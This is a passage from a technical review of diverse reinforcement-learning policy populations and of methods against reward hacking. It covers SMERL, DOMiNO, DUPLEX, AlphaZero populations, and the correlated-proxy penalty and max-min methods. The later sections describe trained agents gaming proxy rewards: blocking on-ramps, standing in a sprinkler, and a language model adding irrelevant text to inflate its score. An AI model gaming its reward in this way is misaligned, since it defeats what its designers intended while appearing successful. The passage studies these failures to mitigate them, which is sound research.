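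The first condition also limits which changes a population can handle. In the two-action example with $r(a)=1$ and $r(b)=0.8$, suppose that $a$ starts earning nothing. The best policy is now "always $b$", but it earned 0.2 less than the optimum in the original environment, so a population with $\varepsilon=0.1$ can't contain it. The best policy the population can contain has $p=\tfrac12$ and earns 0.4, half of what "always $b$" earns. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 would allow "always $b$", but it would also allow policies that do worse if the environment doesn't change.

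### SMERL's obstacles, pushes and broken motors

Kumar and colleagues used three simulated bodies: a cheetah that had to reach a goal, and a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper that had to move at a target speed. After training, they either put an obstacle up to 0.6 units high in the path, applied a force to one joint between steps 10 and 15, or switched off some of the motors for up to 100 steps.

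They consider such small changes to be within the theory. But a push or a dead motor alters every policy's movement at least a little, so the second condition can hold only approximately.

To choose a policy, SMERL ran each of its five policies for one episode and kept the one with the highest return. Kumar and colleagues then ran that policy five more times to measure its performance, and repeated everything for three training runs. They compared SMERL with four alternatives:

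- SAC, the standard algorithm on which they built SMERL, with one policy.
- SAC with five policies and no diversity reward.
- SAC with the DIAYN reward always added to the task reward.
- RARL, which trains one policy against an adversary that pushes the body. It got five times as many training steps.

SMERL did at least as well as both plain versions of SAC for each body and type of change, and its return generally fell more slowly as the changes grew. All the methods failed on most tests under the largest changes. Always adding the DIAYN reward worked better than SMERL on the walker with dead motors, but mostly gave similar or worse results elsewhere.

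In eight of the nine combinations of body and change, five SAC policies without a diversity reward also did better than a single SAC policy. Comparing SMERL with a single policy would therefore exaggerate the effect of the diversity reward.

For one training run, Kumar and colleagues list the return of each SMERL policy. This lets us compare the policy that was best before the change with the best of the five afterwards:

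| Body and change | Best policy before the change | Best of the five after it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, force of 300 | −424.1 | −222.7 |
| Cheetah, force of 500 | −669.5 | −283.7 |
| Cheetah, obstacle 0.5 high | −68.5 | −68.5 |
| Walker, force of 50 | 787.6 | 787.6 |
| Walker, force of 70 | 474.8 | 513.9 |
| Walker, obstacle 0.4 high | 500.4 | 613.5 |

The choice of policy made a big difference when a force pushed the cheetah. With an obstacle, the same cheetah policy was best at every height listed, and it scored about as well as it did without the obstacle. Switching policies therefore offered no gain, so if SMERL beat SAC in that run, it was because this one policy performed better. The last column is probably a little too favourable, because the highest of five noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

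Kumar and colleagues chose SMERL's bonus weight and its margin $\varepsilon$ by testing on the cheetah with an obstacle 0.2 high, which was also one of the final tests. They tuned RARL and the combination with DIAYN the same way, and kept all the settings for the other tests. So the cheetah's obstacle results aren't fully independent of the tuning, but those for the other bodies and changes are.

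### DOMiNO's hundred trial runs

Zahavy and colleagues ran a similar test with DOMiNO, using more training runs and choosing the settings without looking at the changed environments. They trained walkers to stand or walk and then altered the body or the physics in four ways taken from an existing benchmark. A fifth change disabled the first two joints for part of every 50 steps. In each changed environment, the procedure was:

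1. Run each of the ten policies for ten episodes.
2. Keep the policy that did best.
3. Run that policy for 40 more episodes and report only their average return.

The fresh episodes in step 3 matter because a policy that did well in the trials only by luck will tend to do worse in them. Zahavy and colleagues divided the result by the return of a single policy trained with the same algorithm on the task reward alone, and averaged over 20 training runs.

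DOMiNO performed about as well as the single policy under small changes and earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward under large ones. It is hard to tell from this ratio whether the walker still worked. For example, if a change reduced the single policy's return from 900 to 200, a ratio of 2 would mean that DOMiNO's return was 400. All the methods' absolute returns fell as the changes grew, though DOMiNO's fell more slowly.

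Zahavy and colleagues tested whether the gain came simply from having ten chances to find a good policy. They trained ten policies on the task reward alone and put them through the same selection. These policies did about as well as the single policy, apparently because all ten had learned the same behaviour. Selection can only help if the policies differ, so this is good evidence that the diversity reward caused the gain. The test did not include ten separately trained networks, which might have differed more than ten policies that share a network.

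Selecting a policy takes 100 episodes in the changed environment. If each lasts 1,000 steps, as in the 2021 experiments, that is 100,000 steps of experience that the single policy was not trained on. Training the single policy for another 100 episodes in the changed environment would have been a stronger baseline. On a real robot, many of the trials would also end in a fall. Fewer trials may be enough, since the population still did better than the single policy with about 30 episodes in total, or three per policy.

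SMERL was again sensitive to its bonus weight. A weight of 0.5 had looked best in the unchanged environment, but it did worse than a weight of 1 after the changes. Fixed weighted sums of the two rewards did worse than either method at many of the settings tested.

The results were more mixed for another two-legged walker, which trained on flat ground. Zahavy and colleagues randomly rescaled the parts of its legs, or added stumps, pits or stairs. They ran each policy for 40 episodes, using the first 10 to choose between policies and the other 30 to measure performance. Diversity helped when the legs were rescaled. On the new terrain, performance dropped abruptly even for the diverse population, which still had an advantage on stumps and pits but not on stairs.

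### Telling the policy what has changed

Trial runs are unnecessary if we can measure the change and give it to the policy as an input. *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX* (Leon, Riccio and colleagues, 2024) extends DOMiNO this way. The network receives the state, the policy's label and a *context*, a list of numbers such as the strength of gravity.

Contexts can vary continuously, so DUPLEX can't keep a running average of each policy's features in every context. Instead, it uses a network to predict the successor features, but prediction errors can quickly destabilize training. DUPLEX addresses this in three ways.

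The method trains two predictors and averages them. For ordinary values, algorithms of this type use the lower of two predictions, because the policy would otherwise favour actions whose value the network overestimates. A lower prediction isn't safer when the quantity is an average knee angle, so if the predictors give 0.2 and 0.4, 0.3 is a more sensible estimate than 0.2.

DUPLEX also adds the policy's expected future randomness, multiplied by a small weight, to its successor features. Leon and colleagues found that this made learning across contexts much more reliable, even when they added it to USFA, an older method that predicts successor features for many tasks. But it also changes the distance between policies, so two policies with the same average features now count as different if one acts more randomly.

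DUPLEX rescales the diversity reward so that its value stays near $1-\rho$ times the task value, where $\rho$ is the optimality ratio. The scale normally changes very slowly, but it adjusts in a single step if the diversity value suddenly exceeds 20 times the task value. This prevents a jump in the predictions from dominating training.

Leon and colleagues found Lagrange multipliers unsatisfactory in complex environments, so they gradually reduce the diversity reward as a policy does worse at the task. With their settings for a racing game, a policy that matches the best one keeps about 54% of its diversity reward, while one that earns 90% as much task reward keeps 41%. This discourages poor policies but doesn't enforce a performance threshold.

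Leon and colleagues compared DUPLEX with DOMiNO in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. They described driving style by brake, throttle and steering use, wheel angles and distance to the edges of the track. In three training runs of at least a week each, DUPLEX learned competitive policies with different styles and lap times. DOMiNO's policies all ended up driving similarly, even with an optimality ratio of 0.01. When Leon and colleagues set DUPLEX's performance threshold to zero, its most diverse policies failed to finish the lap in different ways.

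The racing policies drove on the same track in training and evaluation, so we can't tell from the racing results whether diversity helps after a change. To test this, Leon and colleagues used a simulated walker and a four-legged "ant". Gravity ranged from 6 to 15 m/s² in training (Earth's is 9.8). In the test it was 3 or 24, and the robots had to stay below a lower height limit than any they had trained with. The walker's limit was 0.6, compared with at least 0.8 in training.

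DUPLEX earned more reward in these contexts than UVFA, which trains one value network for many tasks, and showed a wider range of behaviour. Leon and colleagues left out DOMiNO and USFA because both had failed in the training contexts. UVFA lacks a diversity reward, but it also differs from DUPLEX in many other ways, so we can't attribute the gain to diversity. USFA with the added randomness term did learn the training contexts, and would have been a more informative comparison.

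A population may not be necessary for this kind of generalization. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) proposes a single learned representation that covers changes in the reward and the dynamics, though its experiments use only a two-dimensional grid.

### From simulation to a real robot

Cheng and colleagues tested a different kind of change by moving their four-legged robot's policies from simulation to hardware. Depending on the policy, the real robot went either over or around a box 1.4 metres wide and 0.18 metres high. The policy most similar to the expert never went around it.

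The box was within the range of sizes used in simulation, where boxes were up to 0.2 metres high and between 0.8 and 2 metres long. Cheng and colleagues also prepared the policies for the real robot by varying its mass and friction, pushing it at random and delaying its motors by 15 milliseconds. During the hardware test, a motion-capture system tracked the robot, and the robot's height measurements came from the known position of the box.

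The experiment shows that several distinct behaviours can carry over to hardware. It includes no success rates, no comparison with a single policy, and no rule for choosing between the policies, so it doesn't show whether having alternatives made the robot more reliable. Testing that would require, for example, blocking the route over the box so that the robot has to discover that it should go around.

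### Chess, with and without an oracle

A chess program can meet positions unlike any it has trained on, even though the rules stay the same. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) studied such positions with a population based on AlphaZero. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and chooses moves by searching ahead. As in DOMiNO, the population's ten players share one network and the first only tries to win. The others also receive the Van der Waals reward, at a fixed weight. The features are the positions of the pieces and the remaining castling rights. For comparison, they trained an ordinary AlphaZero on as many games as the whole population played.

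The players developed different styles. One tended to advance the pawn in front of its king's knight and put a bishop behind it. Across 3,233 opening positions, the population chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each player searched 400 continuations, but this fell to 1.65 when each searched 100,000.

The main test used puzzles, many of them chosen or composed to confuse chess programs. On one set, a smaller version of AlphaZero solved 3.64% of the positions. When Zahavy and colleagues started its training games from those positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96.23%. So AlphaZero could learn these positions, and had failed mainly because they were unlike its training games.

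Zahavy and colleagues scored the population in two ways. One was perfect selection, which counts a puzzle as solved if any player solves it. This requires an oracle that knows the answer, and it can make a population look much better than it would be in use. If ten players each independently solved 10% of the puzzles, perfect selection would give a score of about 65%, while picking a player at random would give 10%.

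A realistic rule has to choose a player using only the results of the players' searches. Choosing the player that gives its own move the highest value is risky because the highest of ten estimates is often too high, and overestimates are likely in these puzzles. In one drawn position, for example, AlphaZero's network predicted a win. Zahavy and colleagues therefore mostly used a more cautious rule, which picks the player with the lowest estimate among those close to the highest.

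No rule for choosing among the players can solve more puzzles than perfect selection, and a useful rule has to beat the best single player. The population outperformed AlphaZero on the five puzzle sets. Part of this gain didn't depend on selection, because the first player alone matched or beat AlphaZero on most of the sets. Perfect selection added the puzzles that only other players had solved. Zahavy and colleagues report that the realistic rules also picked out correct solutions effectively.

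Full games against AlphaZero show more clearly how much realistic selection adds. On Elo, the usual chess rating scale, the best single player was 30 points stronger than AlphaZero (an expected score of about 54%). The population was 50 points stronger than AlphaZero (about 57%) when a realistic rule chose between the players. Choosing between players therefore added only 20 points. It helped because different players were better in different openings.

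Choosing also takes computation, because every player has to run its own search. If each player searches as much as a single AlphaZero would, ten players need ten times as much computation. This matters in chess because AlphaZero is about 1,000 Elo points weaker if it plays its network's preferred moves without searching.

Some of the benefit may not require a diversity reward. Zahavy and colleagues also combined networks from separate training runs, a comparison missing from the walker tests. These combinations also gained from the differences between their networks, even when all of them were ordinary AlphaZero networks. However, more diverse teams solved more puzzles than less diverse ones.

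### The goal does not change

The SMERL and DOMiNO tests choose a policy by the same score used to judge its success, so the trial runs measured the walker's performance correctly no matter how the change affected it. The chess rules rely on estimates of the game's result, which is the actual goal, though these estimates can be wrong. SMERL's theory allows the reward to change, but the agent then sees the new reward during its trials.

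None of these experiments therefore tests a wrong reward. In the two-action example, suppose $a$ is broken and the population has two policies, $p=1$ and $p=\tfrac12$. If the reward for $a$ drops to 0, one trial of each policy is enough to pick $p=\tfrac12$, which earns 0.4. If the reward for $a$ is still 1, the policies score 1 and 0.9, so $p=1$ is picked, although it achieves nothing. The population contains the better policy in both cases, but the trials identify it only if the reward is right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that SMERL learns several ways to earn the same reward, so its robustness depends on how well that reward matches what the designer wanted.

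## What a diverse population can do when the reward is wrong

If the written reward leaves something out, a diverse population could still help, provided someone who knows what is missing picks the policy. Ghasemi and colleagues designed their method for this purpose, with a focus on robots that work with people, whose preferences may be private or too complex to model. The algorithm would offer a person a small set of policies that all do well on the known objective but differ in other ways, and the person would choose one. Nobody would have to describe the missing preferences in advance, and the person would have the final say over the robot's behaviour.

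Zahavy and colleagues suggest a similar use at the end of their paper on successor features. An engineer who wants a robot to walk in a particular way often trains a policy, adjusts the reward, and repeats until the gait looks right. A population would offer several gaits to choose from in each round, and the choice could also help set the next reward. If the engineer's real preferences are a weighted sum of the features, $w\cdot\phi$, then preferring the first gait to the second implies $w\cdot(\psi_1-\psi_2)\ge 0$, which rules out half of the possible directions of $w$.

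The *proxy reward* is the reward as written, and the *true reward* is the one that would express what the designer wanted. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. Whether a population protects against it depends on how the two rewards differ and on who chooses among its policies.

### The least favourable reward

*Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies the most pessimistic case. The environment stays the same, but the true reward can be $w\cdot\phi$ for any $w$ of length at most 1. The agent sees $w$ before acting and uses whichever policy in its population is best for that reward. The goal is to maximize the value guaranteed across all $w$, which is the robustness objective from the earlier comparison of diversity rewards.

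A single policy is enough for this objective, as the minimax theorem implied there, and this can also be proved directly. Let $\psi^*$ be the shortest vector of successor features that any policy achieves. The achievable vectors form a convex set, so moving from $\psi^*$ towards another achievable $\psi$ can't make the vector shorter, and therefore $\psi\cdot\psi^*\ge\|\psi^*\|^2$ for every policy. Under the reward $w=-\psi^*/\|\psi^*\|$, which has length 1, every policy then earns at most $-\|\psi^*\|$, so no population can guarantee more. The policy with $\psi^*$ guarantees that much alone, because $\psi^*\cdot w\ge-\|\psi^*\|$ for every allowed $w$.

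In the two-action example, $\psi^*$ is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the coin flip's feature vector, which has length 0.707. This is why the coin flip and the pair "always $a$" and "always $b$" have the same guarantee, $-0.707$. With $d$ one-hot features, no population can guarantee more than $-1/\sqrt d$.

The result depends on randomization. "Always $a$" on its own guarantees only $-1$, because the reward could be $-1$ for $a$ and 0 for $b$. If policies must be deterministic, adding "always $b$" raises the guarantee to $-0.707$.

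This helps explain why the algorithm in the worst-case paper finds varied populations. It trains a first policy on a random reward, then repeatedly finds the least favourable reward for the current population and trains a new policy on it. Ordinary training usually ends with a policy that is close to deterministic. In the two-action example, the algorithm would find "always $a$", then "always $b$", and then stop, because no policy earns more than $-0.707$ under the next reward. The pair has the same worst-case reward as one random policy. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the guarantee improves with every policy added before the algorithm stops.

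However, a reward that makes every action equally bad is a strange model of a badly written reward, and it makes the choice of policy irrelevant. *Regret*, the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would earn under the same reward, is arguably a better measure, and by this measure the population is much better than the single policy. In the example, the pair has no regret under any $w$, because one member is always optimal. The single policy, the coin flip, has a regret of 0.707 when $a$ earns 0.707 and $b$ earns $-0.707$.

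### What it is worth to choose later

We can also ask what a population earns on average. Suppose the features are two-dimensional, $w$ has length 1, and all its directions are equally likely. Someone learns $w$ and then picks the better of two policies. What follows is a worked derivation, not a published result. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, so

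$$\max(\psi_1\cdot w,\ \psi_2\cdot w)=\tfrac12(\psi_1+\psi_2)\cdot w+\tfrac12\,|(\psi_1-\psi_2)\cdot w| .$$

The first term averages to zero, because $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely. In the second, $|(\psi_1-\psi_2)\cdot w|$ is $\|\psi_1-\psi_2\|$ times the absolute cosine of a random angle, which averages $2/\pi$. The expected value is therefore

$$\frac{\|\psi_1-\psi_2\|}{\pi}.$$

For "always $a$" and "always $b$" this is $\sqrt2/\pi\approx0.45$. Any single policy, including the coin flip, earns 0 on average. The coin flip matched the pair in the worst case, but its mixture is fixed before the reward is known, so it gains nothing from the choice made afterward.

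This gives some support to measuring diversity by distance, at least for two policies. For larger populations, the expected value is the perimeter of the smallest convex polygon containing all the $\psi_i$, divided by $2\pi$. Adding a third policy at $(0,0)$ raises it from 0.45 to 0.54, but adding one at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ changes nothing, because a policy between two others is never strictly better than both under a reward of the form $w\cdot\phi$. For such rewards, four evenly spaced policies on a line do no better than one at each end. The middle policies help only when the desired reward is not a weighted sum of the features, for example when someone wants a walker to raise its knee halfway.

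The gain also shrinks as the number of features grows, because a random direction is then usually closer to perpendicular to the difference between two policies. The gain is 0.32 times the distance with two features and about 0.08 times the distance with 24, the number Zahavy and colleagues used for their simulated walker.

So far the written reward has played no part. Suppose now that the true reward is the written reward plus an unknown part $u\cdot\phi$, where $u$ has length $c$ and a random direction. The first policy is the best one for the written reward, and the second earns $L$ less. If we write $A=c\,\|\psi_1-\psi_2\|$, having the second policy available raises the expected true value by

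$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{A^2-L^2}-L\arccos\frac{L}{A}\Big)$$

when $A>L$, and by nothing otherwise. With $L=0.1$ and the same two policies, the gain is 0.40 if $c=1$ but only 0.007 if $c=0.1$. A choice of near-optimal policies is therefore worth having only if the designer left out something important compared with the reward that the alternatives give up.

All these figures hold only if the person always picks the better policy. If the person picks it with probability $q$, however much better it is, the gain in the first calculation is multiplied by $2q-1$. Someone who is right three times out of four gets half the gain, and someone who guesses at random gets none.

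Zahavy and colleagues tested how well a population scores when the best policy is chosen for each reward, using a grid world where an agent collects several kinds of item. They drew 500 random rewards, each giving every kind of item its own value, and averaged the best policy's score across them. Their algorithm optimizes the worst case rather than this average, but it still reached the same average scores with fewer policies than two simpler methods, which trained on random rewards or on one feature at a time. It needed two policies to average 0.07, while the simpler methods each needed four. To average 0.1, it needed four policies, while the simpler methods needed seven and nine.

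An agent that knows the weights $w$ can do better than picking one policy. In each state, it can take the action with the highest predicted value under any policy in the population, a method called generalized policy improvement. Zahavy and colleagues prove that this never does worse than the best single member. For example, an agent with one policy for collecting apples and another for collecting pears could combine them to collect both. But the method requires $w$, which a person doesn't supply by pointing at a preferred gait.

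### When the best score comes from an exploit

The calculations above assume that the population contains a policy worth choosing, but the near-optimality constraint can exclude such policies. Suppose an exploit earns 100 on the proxy, while the honest behaviour the designer wanted earns 95. With $\alpha=0.9$ the threshold is 90, so the honest policy qualifies and a person might choose it. If honest behaviour earns only 60, the constraint excludes it. The designer would have to lower $\alpha$ to 0.6, which also lets in every other policy that earns at least 60, good or bad.

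Policies can also mix the two behaviours. Take a single state with three actions:

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 60 | 1 |
| Exploit | 100 | −1 |

To earn 90 on the proxy, a policy must choose the exploit at least 75% of the time. If it is honest the rest of the time, its true value is $0.25-0.75=-0.5$, and no other qualifying policy does better. Anyone choosing from a population with $\alpha=0.9$ therefore gets at most $-0.5$, while a policy that does nothing earns 0.

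Better training can make this worse. Until training finds the exploit, the best known value is 60 and the threshold is 54, so honest policies qualify. Once the policy that sets the threshold finds the exploit, the threshold rises to 90. An honest policy from an early round of Diverse Successive Policies would remain in the population, but DOMiNO's multipliers would push its honest policies towards the exploit. The diversity reward could also lead training to the exploit, since it sends policies to states they might not otherwise visit.

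If an honest policy does survive, a person still has to pick it out, or it has to be selected using a measurement that doesn't have the proxy's error. Choosing by the proxy, as in the trial runs described earlier, selects the exploit, because it scores 100 and the honest policy scores 95.

People judging the policies can make the same mistake that is built into the proxy reward. In one test environment in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a robot has to water tomatoes, and the proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered. Someone who judged the policies through the robot's camera would presumably also prefer a policy that stands in the sprinkler.

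Even a careful person can't choose well if every policy uses the same exploit. Suppose the exploit and honest behaviour are 1 unit apart in the features, and the robot's arm poses, which affect neither reward, can be up to 5 units apart. Two exploiting policies with arm poses 5 units apart have a squared distance of 25, and making one of them honest raises this only to 26. With the Van der Waals objective and $\ell_0=5$, the two exploits already have the highest possible score, so the diversity reward gives no incentive to find honest behaviour. A person shown ten such policies might conclude that the task can't be done any other way.

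The diversity objective is therefore a second proxy. Its features are the designer's guess about which differences the person will care about, and training can exploit that guess too. For example, the language model mentioned earlier raised its diversity score by adding irrelevant text to its answers.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues take almost the opposite approach and keep one policy close to a *base policy* whose behaviour is already acceptable. They argue that designers write a reward with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for smooth traffic as long as cars are driven the way people usually drive. When the researchers trained a few simulated self-driving cars to maximize average speed, those cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but completely stopped the cars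 on the ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so average speed could track commuting time in ordinary traffic without tracking it when the ramps are blocked.

They define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower value under the true reward than the base policy does. The two rewards may differ by any amount on state-action pairs that the base policy never visits.

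The distance from the base policy is the $\chi^2$ divergence between the two occupancies,

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{d_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1 ,$$

which is zero if they are equal and becomes very large if the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely goes. Let $g$ be the policy's gain over the base policy on the proxy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that its gain on the true reward, in the corresponding units, is at least

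$$\frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big).$$

This suggests maximizing the proxy value minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation. The penalty is smaller when the proxy is more reliable.

In the three-action example, suppose the base policy is idle 50% of the time, honest 49% and exploits 1%. The correlation is then about 0.87 and $\lambda$ is about 15.3:

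| Policy | Proxy value | True value | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Proxy value minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.4 | 0.48 | 0 | 30.4 |
| Always honest | 60 | 1 | 1.02 | 44.4 |
| Always exploit | 100 | −1 | 9.95 | −51.8 |

The penalty reverses the ranking of the last two policies. The policy with the highest penalized value still chooses the exploit just under 5% of the time, but its true value is about 0.91, compared with at most $-0.5$ for the near-optimal population. However, unlike the population, the penalty uses a trusted policy and an estimate of $r$.

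Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments. Besides traffic and tomatoes, there was a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and a simulator of diabetes patients whose proxy emphasized the cost of insulin over health. In the fifth, a language model trained on a small reward model, with a larger reward model as the true reward. The median true rewards over five training runs were:

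| Environment | Base policy | Proxy only | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.94 | – |

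Both penalties in the table use $\chi^2$, and they are equivalent for the language model, where each answer counts as a single action. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the language model on the true reward, because they found that enough optimization could also hack the larger reward model.

The glucose results show why it is better to compare occupancies than action probabilities. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. This change increases a penalty on occupancies much more than a penalty on action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no type of penalty on action probabilities can give a general guarantee like the one above.

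On the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. Staying close to the base policy rules out good policies that behave very differently, along with the bad ones. The table reports the best results over a range of penalty strengths, and Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to tell which strength was best, so it shows what the penalty can achieve when tuned well.

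### Planning for every reward that fits

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) keeps the base policy and the correlation $r$ but optimizes the policy's worst case over all rewards that have this correlation with the proxy. Like the policy with the shortest $\psi$, the result is a single policy meant to be acceptable whatever the true reward is, with no later choice between policies.

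The worst case has an exact formula. Put both rewards on a scale where the base policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is then $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times something uncorrelated with it. The policy gains $rg$ on the first part. On the second it can lose up to $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$, before multiplying by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, because $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ limits how much the change in occupancy can affect any reward on this scale. The guaranteed gain is therefore

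$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

A little algebra shows that this bound is positive in exactly the same cases as the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, namely when $g>\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so both guarantee improvement over the base policy for the same policies. The newer bound is tighter. For "always honest" in the example, it guarantees a true value of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the older one.

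Liu and colleagues compared their method with the occupancy penalty in the same five environments. They re-ran the base policies and the penalty, so the scores differ somewhat from those above:

| Environment | Base, true reward | Penalty, true reward | Max-min, true reward | Penalty, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
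| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policy has a better worst case everywhere, often by a huge margin, but a lower true reward on traffic, tomatoes and the language model. The comparison of true rewards is biased towards the penalty, which was tuned using the true reward. Liu and colleagues instead picked $r$ by the worst case, which a designer could do in practice.

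On the worst-case scale, the base policy scores exactly 0 and every trained policy in the table scores below 0. The best possible max-min policy can't score below 0, so training fell well short of it. Most of the trained policies improved on the true reward, but neither guarantee explains why.

Results also depended heavily on $r$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no known principled way to choose it. They tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. On the traffic task, the max-min policy beat the base policy on the true reward only at 0.3 and 0.4. On the tomato task, it beat the base policy at five of the nine values.

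The penalty performed poorly partly because of how it was implemented. Both methods train a classifier to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state-action pair than the base policy. Liu and colleagues found that the original version updated this classifier too rarely, so the policy could go where the base policy never went without receiving the full penalty. Updating the classifier more often improved the worst case in every environment where they tried this, but lowered the true reward on traffic and tomatoes.

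A second version of Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. On the pandemic task, this version raised the true reward to $-9.90$. When the worst case covered only the features used in training, the policy's guaranteed gain was 0.65 standard deviations. It fell to $-0.17$ when they added political cost, which the proxy had left out. So this version depends on a good choice of features, just as a diverse population does. It also produces the weights of the least favourable reward, which a designer can use to find where the proxy is weak. On the traffic task, for most of the policies, the largest weight was on the distance between cars.

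### A comparison still to be made

None of the studies discussed here trains a diverse population on a hackable proxy and then measures the true reward of the policy someone picks from it. Liu and colleagues' closest comparison is an ensemble of reward models for the language model, which varies the rewards but still trains one policy. That policy reached a true reward of 16.12, slightly above the base policy and below both other methods. Liu and colleagues also suggest training a policy against several randomly drawn proxies, but point out that a few proxies may miss the important errors and many would take a lot of computation.

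Their five environments would suit a test of diverse populations, because the experimenters know the true reward. They could train ten policies on each proxy and record the highest true reward among them, the best that any choice could achieve. They could then show people recordings of the policies, ask them to pick one, and compare its true reward with the highest. The optimality ratio would need adjusting first, since the proxy scores that Liu and colleagues report are negative in three of the environments.

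One could also combine the two approaches by limiting each policy's distance from a trusted policy instead of requiring near-optimality. The offline method of Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues does something similar with its imitation constraint. In the three-action example, requiring $\sqrt{\chi^2}\le1.1$ would stop any policy from exploiting more than about 12% of the time. "Always idle" and "always honest" would both still qualify, and a person should be able to choose between them easily.
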